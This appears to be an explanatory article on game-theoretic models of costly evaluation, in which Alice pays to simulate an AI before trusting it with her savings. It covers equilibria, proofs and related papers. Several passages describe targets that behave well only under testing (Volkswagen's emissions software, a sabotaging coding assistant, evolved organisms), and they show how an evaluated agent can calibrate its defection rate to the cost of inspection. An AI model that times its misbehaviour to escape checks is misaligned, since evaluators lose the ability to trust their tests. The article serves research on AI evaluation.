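# Costly evaluation of strategic players, and whether it secures cooperation without commitment

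## Trust, commitment and what it means to evaluate a player

Costly evaluation of strategic players is a problem in game theory, the formal study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. One party has to decide whether to rely on another, and can first pay to find out what the other will do. The other party knows this and takes it into account when choosing. For example, a buyer might have a mechanic inspect a used car, or a company might test an AI system before using it. The main question is whether the option to evaluate is enough to make both sides cooperate. In the models studied so far, this option can leave both sides better off, but it does not secure cooperation by itself, largely because a party that always passes inspection gives the inspector a reason to stop paying for inspections.

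For most of its history, game theory was about human players, or firms and countries run by humans. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, asked what changes when one player is a program that the other can run in advance. Their main example is about money.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. She is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it for her. If Bobble and its AI cooperate, the arrangement earns $50,000, and Alice and Bobble split the profit evenly. But Bobble might instead have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Alice can trust Bobble with her savings or walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the possibilities are:

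| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This is the base game, which the two would play if neither could evaluate the other. It is a variation on a game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. Where chance enters, each player tries to maximise their average payoff. Players may still care about risk, because the payoff numbers already include their attitude to it, as Turocy and von Stengel explain in *Game Theory* (2003).

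A best response is a strategy that pays a player at least as much as any alternative, given what the other player does. If Alice trusts, Bobble's best response is to defect, which pays it 150 instead of 25. If Bobble defects, Alice's best response is to walk out, which pays her 0 instead of −100. Once she walks out, Bobble gets nothing whatever it has told its AI, so it has no reason to change its instructions. The pair "walk out, defect" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The pair "trust, cooperate" would pay both of them 25, but it is not an equilibrium, since Bobble could gain another 125 by defecting. Alice can see this from the table, so she walks out, and both get 0 instead of 25.

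Randomising does not make the deal work. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, while a pure strategy picks one action. Suppose Bobble cooperates with probability *p*. Trusting then pays Alice 25*p* − 100(1 − *p*) on average, or 125*p* − 100, which is more than the zero she gets by walking out only when *p* exceeds 0.8. At exactly 0.8 she is indifferent between the two, and only then could she sensibly randomise herself, because giving any probability to a worse action lowers her average payoff. This is the indifference principle, which says that a player who mixes in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from every action in the mix. A player's probabilities therefore depend on the *other* player's payoffs, which Turocy and von Stengel consider the least intuitive thing about mixed equilibria. Bobble's 80% comes from Alice's payoffs of 25 and −100, so doubling what Bobble can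 steal would not change it.

The same principle applies to Bobble. If Alice trusts with probability *t*, Bobble expects 25*t* from cooperating and 150*t* from defecting, and the two are equal only when *t* is zero. So if there is any chance that Alice will trust, Bobble strictly prefers to defect, but if Bobble is certain to defect, Alice strictly prefers to leave. She therefore leaves with certainty in every equilibrium of the base game. Bobble's choice then has no effect on its payoff, so it can defect with any probability of at least one fifth. Below that, Alice would prefer to trust. Both players get zero in all of these equilibria.

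### Two kinds of commitment

The difficulty would disappear if Bobble could move first and bind itself. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader fixes a strategy, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. If Bobble leads and commits to cooperating, Alice trusts it and they get 25 each. She walks out if it commits to defecting, so Bobble commits to cooperating. Commitment here means being able to bind oneself to an action one would later prefer not to take. Once Bobble has Alice's savings, it would rather keep them, but its commitment prevents that.

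The result is a strict Pareto improvement on the base game, meaning that both players gain. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer call a game a "generalised trust game" if letting the second player commit to a pure action makes both players strictly better off than in every equilibrium of the base game. The second player has to be the one who commits, because if Alice bound herself to trust, Bobble would take the 150.

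The definition's restriction to pure actions also matters. Suppose Bobble could bind itself to a mixed strategy, so that Alice sees the probabilities but not how the draw will come out. It would then cooperate 80% of the time, the lowest rate at which Alice is still willing to trust (assuming she trusts when indifferent). Bobble would average 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50, and Alice would average zero.

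Evaluation can partly substitute for a commitment by Bobble. Suppose Bobble has to settle the AI's instructions before Alice decides, and she can pay to see them. If she looks, she is in the follower's position, because she knows Bobble's choice and responds to it. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues describes this arrangement as one player paying to have the other make a commitment. But in the leader-follower game, the follower always sees the leader's move for free, whereas Alice has to decide whether looking is worth the money. Unlike the leader, Bobble also doesn't know whether she will look when it writes the instructions, so it can gamble that she won't.

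That gamble is the reason for a second commitment, this time by Alice, which is easy to confuse with the first. If Bobble were certain that Alice would evaluate the AI and turn away a dishonest one, it would do best to cooperate. But if Bobble is certain to cooperate, Alice gains nothing from the evaluation and would do better to trust blindly and keep the fee. For Bobble to count on the evaluation, Alice would have to commit to it, for instance by paying the programmer in advance and showing Bobble the receipt. This promise is much easier to keep than a promise to be honest with $150,000 within reach, since Alice only has to resist saving the fee.

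Alice must also commit to acting on what she finds. In the trust game she hardly needs this second commitment, because nobody wants to hand over savings to an AI that will certainly steal them. It becomes a problem when the evaluation reveals only a probability of stealing, because she may find that the AI is slightly dishonest but still worth hiring.

Unless stated otherwise, "without commitment" means that Bobble cannot bind itself to cooperate and Alice cannot bind herself to evaluate or to act on the result.

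### What counts as evaluation

Evaluation is any costly step through which Alice learns something about Bobble's choice before she makes her own. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples for AI agents: reading the source code and reasoning about it, or copying the agent and running the copy in a simulated environment. Both take effort, which the models represent as a fixed cost. In Alice's story, the cost is the $7,000 she pays a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage.

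Audits and inspections are similar, except that often the inspector checks something the other party has already done, and the consequence of failing is a penalty instead of a lost deal. Turocy and von Stengel describe a software vendor who can inspect whether a customer is keeping to the terms of a licence. Inspecting costs money, and a customer caught breaking the terms has to pay a heavy penalty. Much like Alice, the vendor has to decide whether checking is worth it against someone who has already taken the chance of a check into account.

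Papers use the term "evaluation" differently. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use "testing" and "evaluation" interchangeably for methods that draw conclusions mainly from examples of a system's input-output behaviour. They include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, but exclude formal verification, mathematical proof and informal reasoning about a system's design. That boundary suits a discussion of test suites. In the strategic problem, however, what Alice learns and what it costs her matter more than how she gets the information, so evaluation here includes reading the code as well as running it.

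Older models of trust tend to leave out the cost of evaluation. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), which uses evolutionary game theory (the study of how more successful strategies spread through a population), points out that theories of repeated interaction traditionally let an agent tell instantly and for free whether an action it has observed was cooperative. The paper defines trust as reduced monitoring, instead of following the common practice of equating it with high levels of cooperation. By that definition, if Alice hires the programmer, gets a clean report and then hands over her savings, she has not shown Bobble much trust, even though she has played the move that the table calls "trust". Both usages are reasonable. In the trust game, "trust" is the name of the move, and "blind trust" means making that move without checking first.

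All of this assumes that what Alice inspects is what she will later deal with. The 2023 paper lists this as a limitation of its approach, since a dishonest party could share fake source code or change the code afterward. In a similar example from the 2025 paper, HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them after a firmware update, with a delay of several months that made the change harder to detect.

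### Oblivious and strategic targets

The simplest case is a target whose behaviour does not depend on whether anyone evaluates it. Suppose the maker of Alice's AI did not consider inspection, and Alice believes, from what she knows of similar products, that the AI will cooperate with probability *q*. Without evaluating, the most she can expect is the larger of 125*q* − 100 and zero. With an accurate evaluation, she trusts an honest AI and refuses a dishonest one, so she expects 25*q* before the fee. The difference is the value of information, which is how much more she expects to gain, before the fee, by learning the other player's choice before acting.

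At *q* = 0.9, Alice expects 12.5 without the evaluation and 22.5 with it, so the information is worth 10 and she should pay the programmer's fee of 7. At *q* = 0.95 the information is worth only 5, so she should trust without evaluating. Its value is 25*q* up to *q* = 0.8 and 100(1 − *q*) beyond that. It peaks at 20 when *q* = 0.8, where she is indifferent between trusting and leaving. A fee of 7 is worth paying when *q* is between 0.28 and 0.93. This is a one-person problem that needs no game theory, because *q* doesn't depend on what Alice plans to do.

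Tests can provide very persuasive evidence about a target of this kind. The 2025 paper considers a coding assistant that is equally likely to be sound or misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers do not want. If a misaligned assistant would sabotage a fixed 1% of its tasks at random, then after 1,000 clean tests the odds that the tested assistant is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues present this as a naive argument. It is naive because it assumes that the sabotage rate is fixed.

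If whoever chose the target expected the evaluation, *q* is no longer fixed. Bobble has good reason to send an honest AI if it thinks Alice will check, and a thief if it thinks she will trust blindly. Alice therefore cannot estimate *q* first and then decide whether to evaluate, because a sound estimate has to account for Bobble's guess about her decision. The prospect of a check may be enough to keep Bobble honest. But expecting a check can also help someone defeat it. Volkswagen put software into diesel cars that detected an emissions test and switched temporarily to a low-emission mode, so the tests measured how the cars ran in that mode rather than how they ran on the road.

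### Who makes the choice

The Volkswagen cars carried out the manufacturer's strategy. The models of evaluation similarly distinguish the agent that Alice inspects from the party that selected it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, recommend this division for a related setting, in which two people each submit a program to play on their behalf and the programs can read each other's code. The problem is confusing from a program's point of view, because it has to predict an opponent that is predicting it, and if each program begins by running the other, neither finishes. But for the two people choosing the programs, it is an ordinary game, and Nash equilibrium applies as usual. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this analysis requires the designers to be rational and leaves open how the program itself should learn or reason.

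Bobble's strategic decision is which AI to send Alice. Once sent, the AI follows a fixed rule of behaviour, perhaps with some randomness in it. In the words of the 2024 paper, Alice "can simulate the robot but not Bob", where Bob is the robot's owner in that version. Suppose Bobble's strategy is to toss a coin and send an honest AI on heads and a thieving one on tails. Alice can learn from a perfect inspection which AI she has received, but that AI is only one result of the strategy. If she skips the inspection, she is betting on the coin toss, which she could not have predicted however well she reads code.

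An AI that reasons strategically for itself does not necessarily change this picture. Someone who asks a language model to write software can test the software thoroughly and still have no access to the reasoning behind it. The model is then in Bobble's place, and the software is the product. An AI that settles its plans while unobserved and is inspected later is in much the same situation, because its earlier self made the choice and the evaluator sees the result.

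Whatever selects the target need not think at all. Farmers who weed their fields by eye have, over generations, bred weeds that look like the crop, which biologists call Vavilovian mimicry. The weeds don't plan this. Those that resemble the crop survive because the farmer mistakes them for it. The 2025 paper gives a computational parallel from work by Wilke and colleagues, who evolved digital organisms and checked their replication rates during particular episodes to avoid fast replicators. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. The theory requires only that a target behave *as if* someone had chosen it with the evaluation in mind. An evaluator who repeatedly discards what fails and keeps what passes may therefore end up with a strategic opponent that nobody designed.

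## Paying to learn exactly what the other player will do

Alice and Bobble each have to guess what the other will do. Game theorists handle this by treating the check as one of Alice's moves and looking for the equilibria of the larger game. Solan and Yariv studied an early version in *Games with Espionage*, where players can buy noisy information about what their opponents have decided to do. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues studied a simpler case where one player can buy perfect information at a fixed price, which makes the trust game easy enough to solve by hand.

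### One extra action

The base game can be any two-player game in which each player has a finite number of actions. The evaluator gets one extra action, called "simulate". If she chooses it, she learns which action the other player has chosen and plays her best response. Both players then receive the base game's payoffs for those actions, except that the cost of simulating, *c*, is subtracted from hers.

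In the trust game, Alice's best response is to trust an honest AI and walk out on a dishonest one. Simulating therefore pays her 25 − *c* if Bobble cooperates and −*c* if it defects, because in that case she has spent the fee and has no deal. With the programmer's fee of 7 (in thousands of dollars, as before), the game becomes:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
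| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Only the last row is new. Alice could also pay for the programmer's report and then ignore it, but that would never be worth the money, so one row is enough. Otherwise this is an ordinary game in which Alice picks a row and Bobble picks a column, each without knowing the other's choice.

The new row assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate and reveals the exact action even if the AI decides at random. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 paper with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using an internal random number generator. Pure-strategy simulation, their name for this kind of evaluation, predicts the robot's actual throw, so the simulator wins every time. It therefore makes no difference whether Bobble tosses a coin to decide which AI to send or sends an AI that tosses the coin itself.

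Only Alice can simulate, and Bobble, the AI, knows that she has the option and what it costs her. Bobble either does not learn that Alice is simulating it or cannot react to this. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may be difficult to achieve as situations become more complicated and AI agents more capable.

Finally, Alice always plays a best response to what she learns, which rules out threats she would not want to carry out. For instance, she cannot get a larger share of the profit by threatening to walk out on an honest AI, because once she knows the AI is honest, walking out would cost her 25. The 2023 paper lists this as one limit on how widely its results apply.

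### Solving the trust game

The best outcome one could hope for is Alice always simulating and Bobble always cooperating, which would give them payoffs of 18 and 25 respectively. This is not an equilibrium, because if Bobble always cooperates, Alice does better to trust Bobble without simulating and save the fee.

Suppose Alice simulates at least some of the time in equilibrium. Bobble must then both cooperate and defect with positive probability, because Alice would have no reason to simulate if she were sure what it would do. Bobble will mix only if both actions give it the same expected payoff. Defecting gives it nothing when Alice simulates or walks out, so she must sometimes trust blindly. Alice therefore mixes between trusting and simulating, and Bobble mixes between cooperating and defecting. By the indifference principle, each player's probabilities must make the other's two actions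 equally good.

Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's two options then pay:

- Trust blindly: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*
- Simulate: 25(1 − *d*) − 7 = 18 − 25*d*

These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. Simulating always costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble defects, so the two options are equally good when the average saving equals the fee.

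Now let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates. If Bobble cooperates, Bobble gets 25 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. If Bobble defects, Bobble gets 150 when she trusts blindly and nothing when she simulates, an average of 150(1 − *s*). The two payoffs are equal when 1 − *s* = 25/150, so Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

At *d* = 0.07, both of Alice's formulas give her 16.25, and Bobble gets 25. Alice would get zero if she walked out, and neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a simulation equilibrium, which Kovařík and colleagues define as a Nash equilibrium in which the evaluator simulates with positive probability. Both players do strictly better than in the base game, where they get nothing.

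Over 600 separate deals like this one, Alice would on average simulate in 500 and find a dishonest AI in 35 of them, which she would turn away. She would trust the AI without simulating in the other 100 and lose her savings in 7 of them. The remaining 558 deals would go through honestly. Alice averages 8.75 less per deal than the 25 she would get if Bobble could commit to honesty. About 5.83 of this goes on programmers' fees, 1.75 is profit she misses when Bobble defects, and 1.17 is theft. Bobble also misses profit when it defects, but what it steals exactly makes up for that, so it does as well as it would with a binding commitment. Alice therefore bears the whole cost of Bobble's inability to commit.

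The game also still has equilibria in which Alice walks out and both players get zero, which is one reason the option to simulate does not guarantee cooperation. There are fewer of these equilibria than in the base game, where Bobble could cooperate up to 80% of the time and Alice would still walk out. Now Bobble can cooperate at most 28% of the time, because above that Alice would do better to pay the fee of 7 for the chance of finding an honest AI and earning 25.

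### General formulas

The same calculation works for any trust game of this form, in which walking out pays both players zero:

- Bobble's defection rate = *c* ÷ Alice's loss from a theft
- Alice's simulation rate = 1 − (Bobble's payoff from cooperating ÷ its payoff from a successful theft)
- Alice's average payoff = her gain from an honest deal − *c* × (1 + her gain ÷ her loss)

Bob's average payoff is what it gets from an honest deal. In the 2024 paper's trust game, which uses slightly different numbers, an honest deal pays each player 20, a theft moves 100 from Alice to Bob, and simulation costs 2. Bob then defects 2% of the time and Alice simulates 80% of the time. Alice averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20.

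As in any mixed equilibrium, each player's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. If a successful theft paid Bobble 300 instead of 150, he would still defect 7% of the time, but Alice would simulate eleven times in twelve instead of five in six. Neither player's average payoff would change. If instead a theft cost Alice 200 rather than 100, the defection rate would halve to 3.5%, and her average payoff would rise to about 17.1. With more to lose, she would switch to simulating every deal at a lower rate of theft, and Bobble cannot profit from stealing if she does that. He therefore has to steal less often to keep her willing to trust blindly some of the time.

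The simulation equilibrium also disappears if simulation costs too much. In the original game, Alice's average payoff is 25 − 1.25*c*, which falls to zero at *c* = 20, and above that she would rather walk out.

| Fee | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
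| Above 20 | at least 20% | never | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows describe the simulation equilibrium, and the last describes the walk-out equilibria, which are the only ones left at that price.

### Why the information is worth exactly what it costs

The cutoff of 20 is also the highest value that information about Bobble's choice can have for Alice, which she would reach if Bobble cooperated 80% of the time. This is no coincidence. In any simulation game, the evaluator's payoff from simulating is

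best payoff without simulating + value of information − *c*.

The evaluator should always simulate if the value of the information is greater than *c*, and never if it is less, so if she simulates only some of the time, the two must be equal. In the trust game, Alice would find a fee of 7 worth paying if an oblivious target's chance of cooperating were anywhere between 28% and 93%. A strategic target cooperates exactly 93% of the time, at the upper edge of that range.

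Alice therefore gains nothing, on average, from simulating instead of trusting blindly. In the 600 deals, her 500 simulations cost 3,500 and save her from 35 thefts of 100 each, which is also 3,500. Simulation is still valuable to her because it deters Bobble from defecting more often, and without the prospect of it they would have no deal at all. A count of uncovered thefts leaves out this deterrence, so the programmer's work would seem to barely pay for itself.

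Kovařík and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the base game survives the addition of simulation exactly when *c* is at least the value of information about the evaluated player's strategy in that equilibrium. If that strategy is pure, the evaluator already knows what the other player will do, so the information is worth nothing. Every pure equilibrium of the base game therefore survives for any *c* ≥ 0, including the one in which Bobble always defects and Alice always walks out.

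### What changes when simulation gets cheaper

Perhaps surprisingly, Alice doesn't simulate more often when the programmer charges less. In the table above, she simulates five times in six whether the fee is 1 or 15, and only Bobble's behaviour changes.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any finite base game, the possible costs divide into a finite number of intervals. As the cost *c* changes within an interval, the evaluator's equilibrium strategy can stay the same while the evaluated player's strategy changes linearly with *c*. This again follows from the indifference principle. Alice's probabilities have to keep Bobble indifferent, and Bobble doesn't pay the fee, so she has no reason to adjust them when the fee changes. Bobble's probabilities have to keep Alice indifferent between simulating and not simulating. When simulating costs her one unit more, Bobble has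 to defect more often, by just enough to make the information worth one unit more. In the trust game, this increase is one percentage point.

Breakpoints are the costs at which one interval ends and the next begins, and the nature of the equilibria can change abruptly at them. The trust game has two, at 0 and at 20, but other games can have far more. The 2023 paper gives the example of two people who want to meet in Paris and must each pick a café, with neither benefiting if they pick different ones. Suppose there are two cafés, and meeting is worth 10 to the evaluator at one and 30 at the other. In one equilibrium of the base game, both players randomise, and the evaluated player goes to the less attractive café three times in four. The evaluator averages 7.5 without information and 15 with it, so the information is worth 7.5. This therefore remains an equilibrium only if simulation costs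 at least 7.5, so 7.5 is a breakpoint. With more cafés, there is an equilibrium like this for every group of cafés that the players might randomise over, and each typically has its own breakpoint, so the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of cafés.

The evaluated player's payoff stays the same within an interval because the evaluator's strategy does. This matters if Bobble can influence the cost. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) suggest that someone who wants to be trusted might make the robot easier to understand or subsidise the simulation, while an adversary might obscure its design. In the trust game, lowering the fee from 25 to 15 could be worth a lot to Bobble, since it creates an equilibrium in which Bobble gets 25 instead of nothing. But lowering it from 7 to 1 would add 7.5 to Alice's average payoff and nothing to Bobble's, so Bobble has no reason to pay for that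 reduction within that equilibrium.

If *c* is negative, so that someone pays Alice to simulate, she always does. Bobble knows this, so the game becomes the leader-follower game with Bobble as the leader, and Bobble always cooperates. The 2024 paper gives a reason to doubt that Bobble could bring this about in practice. Even if Bobble made the simulation very simple and paid Alice to run it, she would be tempted to put in less than full effort and keep some of the money.

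If simulation is free but nobody pays Alice to use it, there are equilibria in which Bobble always cooperates and Alice simulates with probability at least 5/6. She may sometimes skip the simulation, but she ends up trusting Bobble either way. However, "walk out, defect" is still an equilibrium.

At the other end, an evaluator will never simulate if the cost exceeds the difference between the best payoff she could get and the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the other player does. In the trust game, that difference is 25 − 0 = 25. Simulation can stop at a lower cost, as it does here at 20.

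### Larger games

The trust game is easy to solve because it has so few actions. Games with many actions are usually much harder. Kovařík and colleagues found that cheap simulation makes games with "generic" payoffs easier to solve, even though it adds an action. Simulation is "cheap" here if its cost is above zero but below the next breakpoint. A result holds for generic payoffs if it holds with probability 1 when every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In practice, this means one can ignore exact ties.

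In such a game, every equilibrium is either pure or has each player mixing between exactly two actions. To see why, consider an equilibrium in which the evaluator sometimes simulates. She cannot always simulate, because the evaluated player would then have a single best action, which she could predict without paying the fee. So she mixes simulation with at least one other action.

As the cost falls towards zero, the evaluated player's strategy settles on one action, which the paper calls the baseline. The evaluator's other action is her best response to it. In the trust game, the baseline is "trust, cooperate". At a positive cost, the evaluated player sometimes deviates from the baseline, and only the most tempting deviation matters.

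The paper measures temptation with an attractiveness ratio. This is the evaluated player's gain from deviating if the evaluator doesn't simulate, divided by their loss if she does. For theft in the trust game, Bobble gains 150 − 25 = 125 if Alice doesn't simulate and loses 25 − 0 = 25 if she does, so the ratio is 5. Alice therefore has to simulate five times as often as she trusts blindly, or five times in six, as before.

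Suppose Bobble could also tell the AI to skim a smaller amount, which would pay Bobble 60 if Alice trusted it blindly and nothing if she simulated and walked out. The ratio for skimming is 35/25, or 1.4. If Alice simulates often enough to make Bobble indifferent about stealing everything, skimming pays it only 60/6 = 10 on average, compared with 25 for cooperating, so it would never skim. Bobble could use both deviations only if their ratios were exactly equal, which doesn't happen with generic payoffs. Other deviations may pay the evaluated player well only if the evaluator responds to them, so the evaluated player would like her to discover them. The same reasoning applies to these with the ratio inverted.

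This structure makes it quick to find *all* the equilibria. Each action of the evaluated player has only one best response, and each action of the evaluator can be paired with only one baseline. Every baseline therefore has at most two candidate deviations, one the evaluated player hopes to hide and one they hope to reveal. This means the number of combinations to check is at most twice the number of actions of whichever player has fewer. For each combination, one solves a game with two actions per player and checks that neither player would prefer some other action. The total time is proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table, which is roughly the time it takes to read the table.

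The trust game is not generic, because both players get zero if Alice walks out, whatever Bobble has done. This tie lets Bobble randomise while Alice walks out for certain, which cannot happen with generic payoffs. Such ties are common in games that unfold in stages, where a player who leaves early makes the later choices irrelevant. Kovařík and colleagues note that their results cover only some of these games and suggest extending the results to the rest.

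### When simulation can help both players

The paper's main positive result is about generalised trust games, where a commitment by the evaluated player would help both sides. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if *c* is low enough, such a game has a simulation equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than every equilibrium of the base game. The result doesn't need generic payoffs. It is Theorem 5 in the full version and Theorem 4 in the conference version.

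The theorem's one condition is that if the evaluator has two best responses to some action of the evaluated player, both must give the evaluated player the same payoff. The trust game meets this condition because Alice has only one best response to an honest AI and only one to a dishonest AI.

The proof constructs the equilibrium in much the same way as in the trust game. Let *b* be the action that the evaluated player would most like to commit to, and let *a* be the evaluator's best response to it. In the trust game, these are "cooperate" and "trust". The argument is simplest if *b* is the only such action:

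1. Both players get more from *a* and *b* than from any equilibrium of the base game, so *a* and *b* cannot be an equilibrium themselves. One player must want to switch. It isn't the evaluator, who is already playing a best response, so the evaluated player must have some profitable deviation *d*.
2. The evaluator must want to respond to *d* with something other than *a*. If *a* were also a best response to *d*, the tie condition would mean that the evaluated player could commit to *d* openly and still get the higher payoff. But *b* was supposed to be the best commitment.
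3. The evaluated player therefore gains from *d* if the evaluator plays *a* blindly and loses from it if she simulates. At some simulation rate in between, the two balance, and the evaluated player is indifferent between *b* and *d*. This rate does not depend on *c*.
4. The evaluator prefers *a* when she faces *b*, because it saves the fee. If *c* is low enough, she prefers to simulate when she faces *d*. Some rate of deviation makes her indifferent, and this rate is proportional to *c*.
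5. As *c* approaches zero, so does the rate of deviation, and both players' payoffs approach what they would get if the evaluated player could commit to *b*. Those payoffs are strictly better than anything in the base game, so for a small enough *c* the new equilibrium is strictly better too.

The rest of the proof shows that neither player wants to use any other action. For the evaluated player, this requires *d* to be the deviation with the highest attractiveness ratio. If there are several possible deviations and several best responses, the authors find the right mixture by solving a smaller auxiliary game between the two players.

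How low *c* has to be depends on how much the evaluator gains by catching the deviation and on how much better commitment is than the base game. The theorem does not give a general figure. In the trust game, any fee below 20 is low enough.

The proof also has to cover games in which the evaluated player has several equally good commitments, and one of these cases turns out differently. Suppose Bobble has two honest AIs to offer. Each needs Alice to set up her account in its own way, and a mismatch would cost both of them far more than the deal is worth. A dishonest AI can steal from either kind of account. Suppose also that Bobble picks one of the honest AIs at random and never sends a thief. If Alice doesn't simulate, she has an even chance of a mismatch, so she would walk out. If she does simulate, she learns which account to set up and gets 25 minus the fee, so she is willing to simulate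 every time as long as the fee is below 25. Bobble then has no reason to cheat. In this equilibrium Bobble always cooperates, even though Alice pays for every simulation and has made no commitment to keep doing so. She keeps paying because she needs to know which account to set up, even when she is sure that Bobble won't send a thief.

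## Why evaluation without commitment does not guarantee cooperation

In the game with two honest AIs, Alice keeps paying for simulation because she needs to know which account to set up. In the ordinary trust game, she can only learn whether the AI is honest, which is not worth paying for if she is already sure. So no equilibrium of the trust game has Bobble cooperating for certain if simulation has any cost, however small.

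### The argument step by step

Suppose there were an equilibrium in which Bobble always cooperated.

1. In equilibrium, each player has correct expectations about the other's strategy. Alice therefore expects an honest AI, and she would trust it whether or not she simulated.
2. Simulating would cost her *c* without changing her decision. If *c* is above zero, she does better to skip it, so she trusts blindly every time.
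3. If Alice trusts blindly every time, Bobble gets 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating, so it defects.
4. This contradicts the assumption that Bobble always cooperates, so there is no such equilibrium.

The argument doesn't depend on the size of the fee or of the temptation. Step 2 holds for any positive fee, even one cent, and step 3 holds even if stealing pays Bobble only a dollar more than honesty.

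The same steps apply to any base game in which the evaluator has a single best response to the cooperative action, and the evaluated player would rather do something else once the evaluator plays that response. The argument fails at step 1 for the two honest AIs, because "cooperate" covers two actions in that game and Alice needs to respond to them differently. For the friends choosing a café in Paris, it fails at step 3, because each wants only to be where the other is going, so a player who expects to be met has no reason to go elsewhere.

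### What a guarantee could mean

The claim that evaluation guarantees cooperation could mean that cooperation is certain in at least one equilibrium, that every equilibrium is cooperative, or that defection becomes arbitrarily rare when the cost of evaluation is low enough. In the trust game, only the last is true.

The argument above rules out guaranteed cooperation whenever simulation has a positive cost. At the programmer's fee of 7, Alice loses fairly little from this. If she always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, she would get 25 − 7 = 18, whereas she averages 16.25 in the simulation equilibrium. The difference of 1.75 is the profit she forgoes on the 7% of deals in which the AI is dishonest.

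Alice therefore gains nothing from being free to skip the simulation. Skipping it one time in six saves her an average of 1.17 per deal in fees, but she loses the same amount to theft. She would be better off if she could commit to simulating every time, and better still if she could commit to a rate just high enough to deter Bobble. Bobble gets 25 either way, so it has no reason to help her commit.

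The hope that every equilibrium is cooperative fails more badly, because the walk-out equilibria survive and the players can still end up with no deal. If Bobble would cooperate with probability *p*, simulating gives Alice an expected payoff of 25*p* − 7, which is no better than walking out when *p* is at most 0.28. The walk-out equilibria therefore require Bobble to defect with a probability of at least 72%, and it has no reason to change its behavior while Alice walks out.

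A lower fee makes these equilibria harder to sustain, because Alice will refuse a cheaper simulation only if she is more confident that Bobble will defect. At a fee of 1, Bobble has to defect at least 96% of the time. When simulation is free, Bobble has to defect every time, but "walk out, defect" is still an equilibrium. Alice doesn't simulate because she expects Bobble to defect, and Bobble gains nothing by sending an honest AI if Alice isn't going to simulate it.

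In the simulation equilibrium, Bobble's defection rate is proportional to the fee, so a low enough fee makes defection arbitrarily rare. This also holds in the other generalised trust games covered by the theorem of Kovařík and colleagues, but the result relies on simulation revealing Bobble's exact action.

### Cheap checks, subsidies and better expectations

Cheap evaluation largely solves the problem in the simulation equilibrium, but it does not remove the equilibrium in which Alice walks out, which survives at any fee. If an automated check cost Alice $100, so that *c* was 0.1, Bobble would defect in one deal out of 1,000, and Alice would average 24.875. A theft would succeed only once in 6,000 deals, because Alice would still catch five dishonest AIs out of six. Higher stakes would not undo this. If a theft cost Alice ten times as much and paid Bobble the same, Bobble would steal a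 tenth as often, and Alice's average loss from theft would stay at one sixth of the fee.

In theory, a subsidy would solve both problems. Alice would always simulate, Bobble would always cooperate, and the walk-out equilibria would disappear. Kovařík and colleagues note that a subsidy would also remove the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects to be simulated can safely go after the stag, because the other hunter will see this and join in.

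However, Kovařík and colleagues questioned in 2024 whether a subsidised evaluator would make a full effort, and here the original argument applies again in a slightly different form. Suppose she can buy either a careful check or a superficial one. If Bobble is certain to cooperate, neither will find a problem, so she has no reason to pay extra for the careful one. The difference in price now replaces *c* in the argument. Whoever pays the subsidy could inspect her reports, but they would then be evaluating a strategic player themselves and would need a reason to keep paying for inspections that never find anything.

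Finally, the players might settle on the better equilibrium, since both prefer it and could agree on it before Alice decides. The walk-out equilibria are also fragile. Suppose Alice means to walk out but occasionally simulates or trusts blindly by mistake. An honest AI earns Bobble 25 after either mistake, while a dishonest one earns 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates by mistake more than five times as often as she trusts by mistake, Bobble strictly prefers to send an honest AI. This is plausible if people take more care to avoid worse mistakes, because when Bobble defects, Alice loses 7 by simulating and 100 by trusting blindly. Game theorists call an equilibrium "proper" if it can withstand occasional mistakes when worse mistakes are far rarer than milder ones. The simulation equilibrium is the only proper equilibrium of this game.

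Relying too heavily on this would be a mistake, because some customers trust out of carelessness and are unlikely to pay for a simulation by accident. Even if the players reach the better equilibrium, Bobble still defects 7% of the time.

### An older dispute about commitment

Economists had already run into a similar problem when they asked what a commitment is worth if the other side cannot see it clearly. They mostly studied firms deciding how much to produce. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a small game in an experiment that illustrates the problem. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first. S and C stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, the economists after whom the sequential and simultaneous versions of the firms' production problem are named.

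| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
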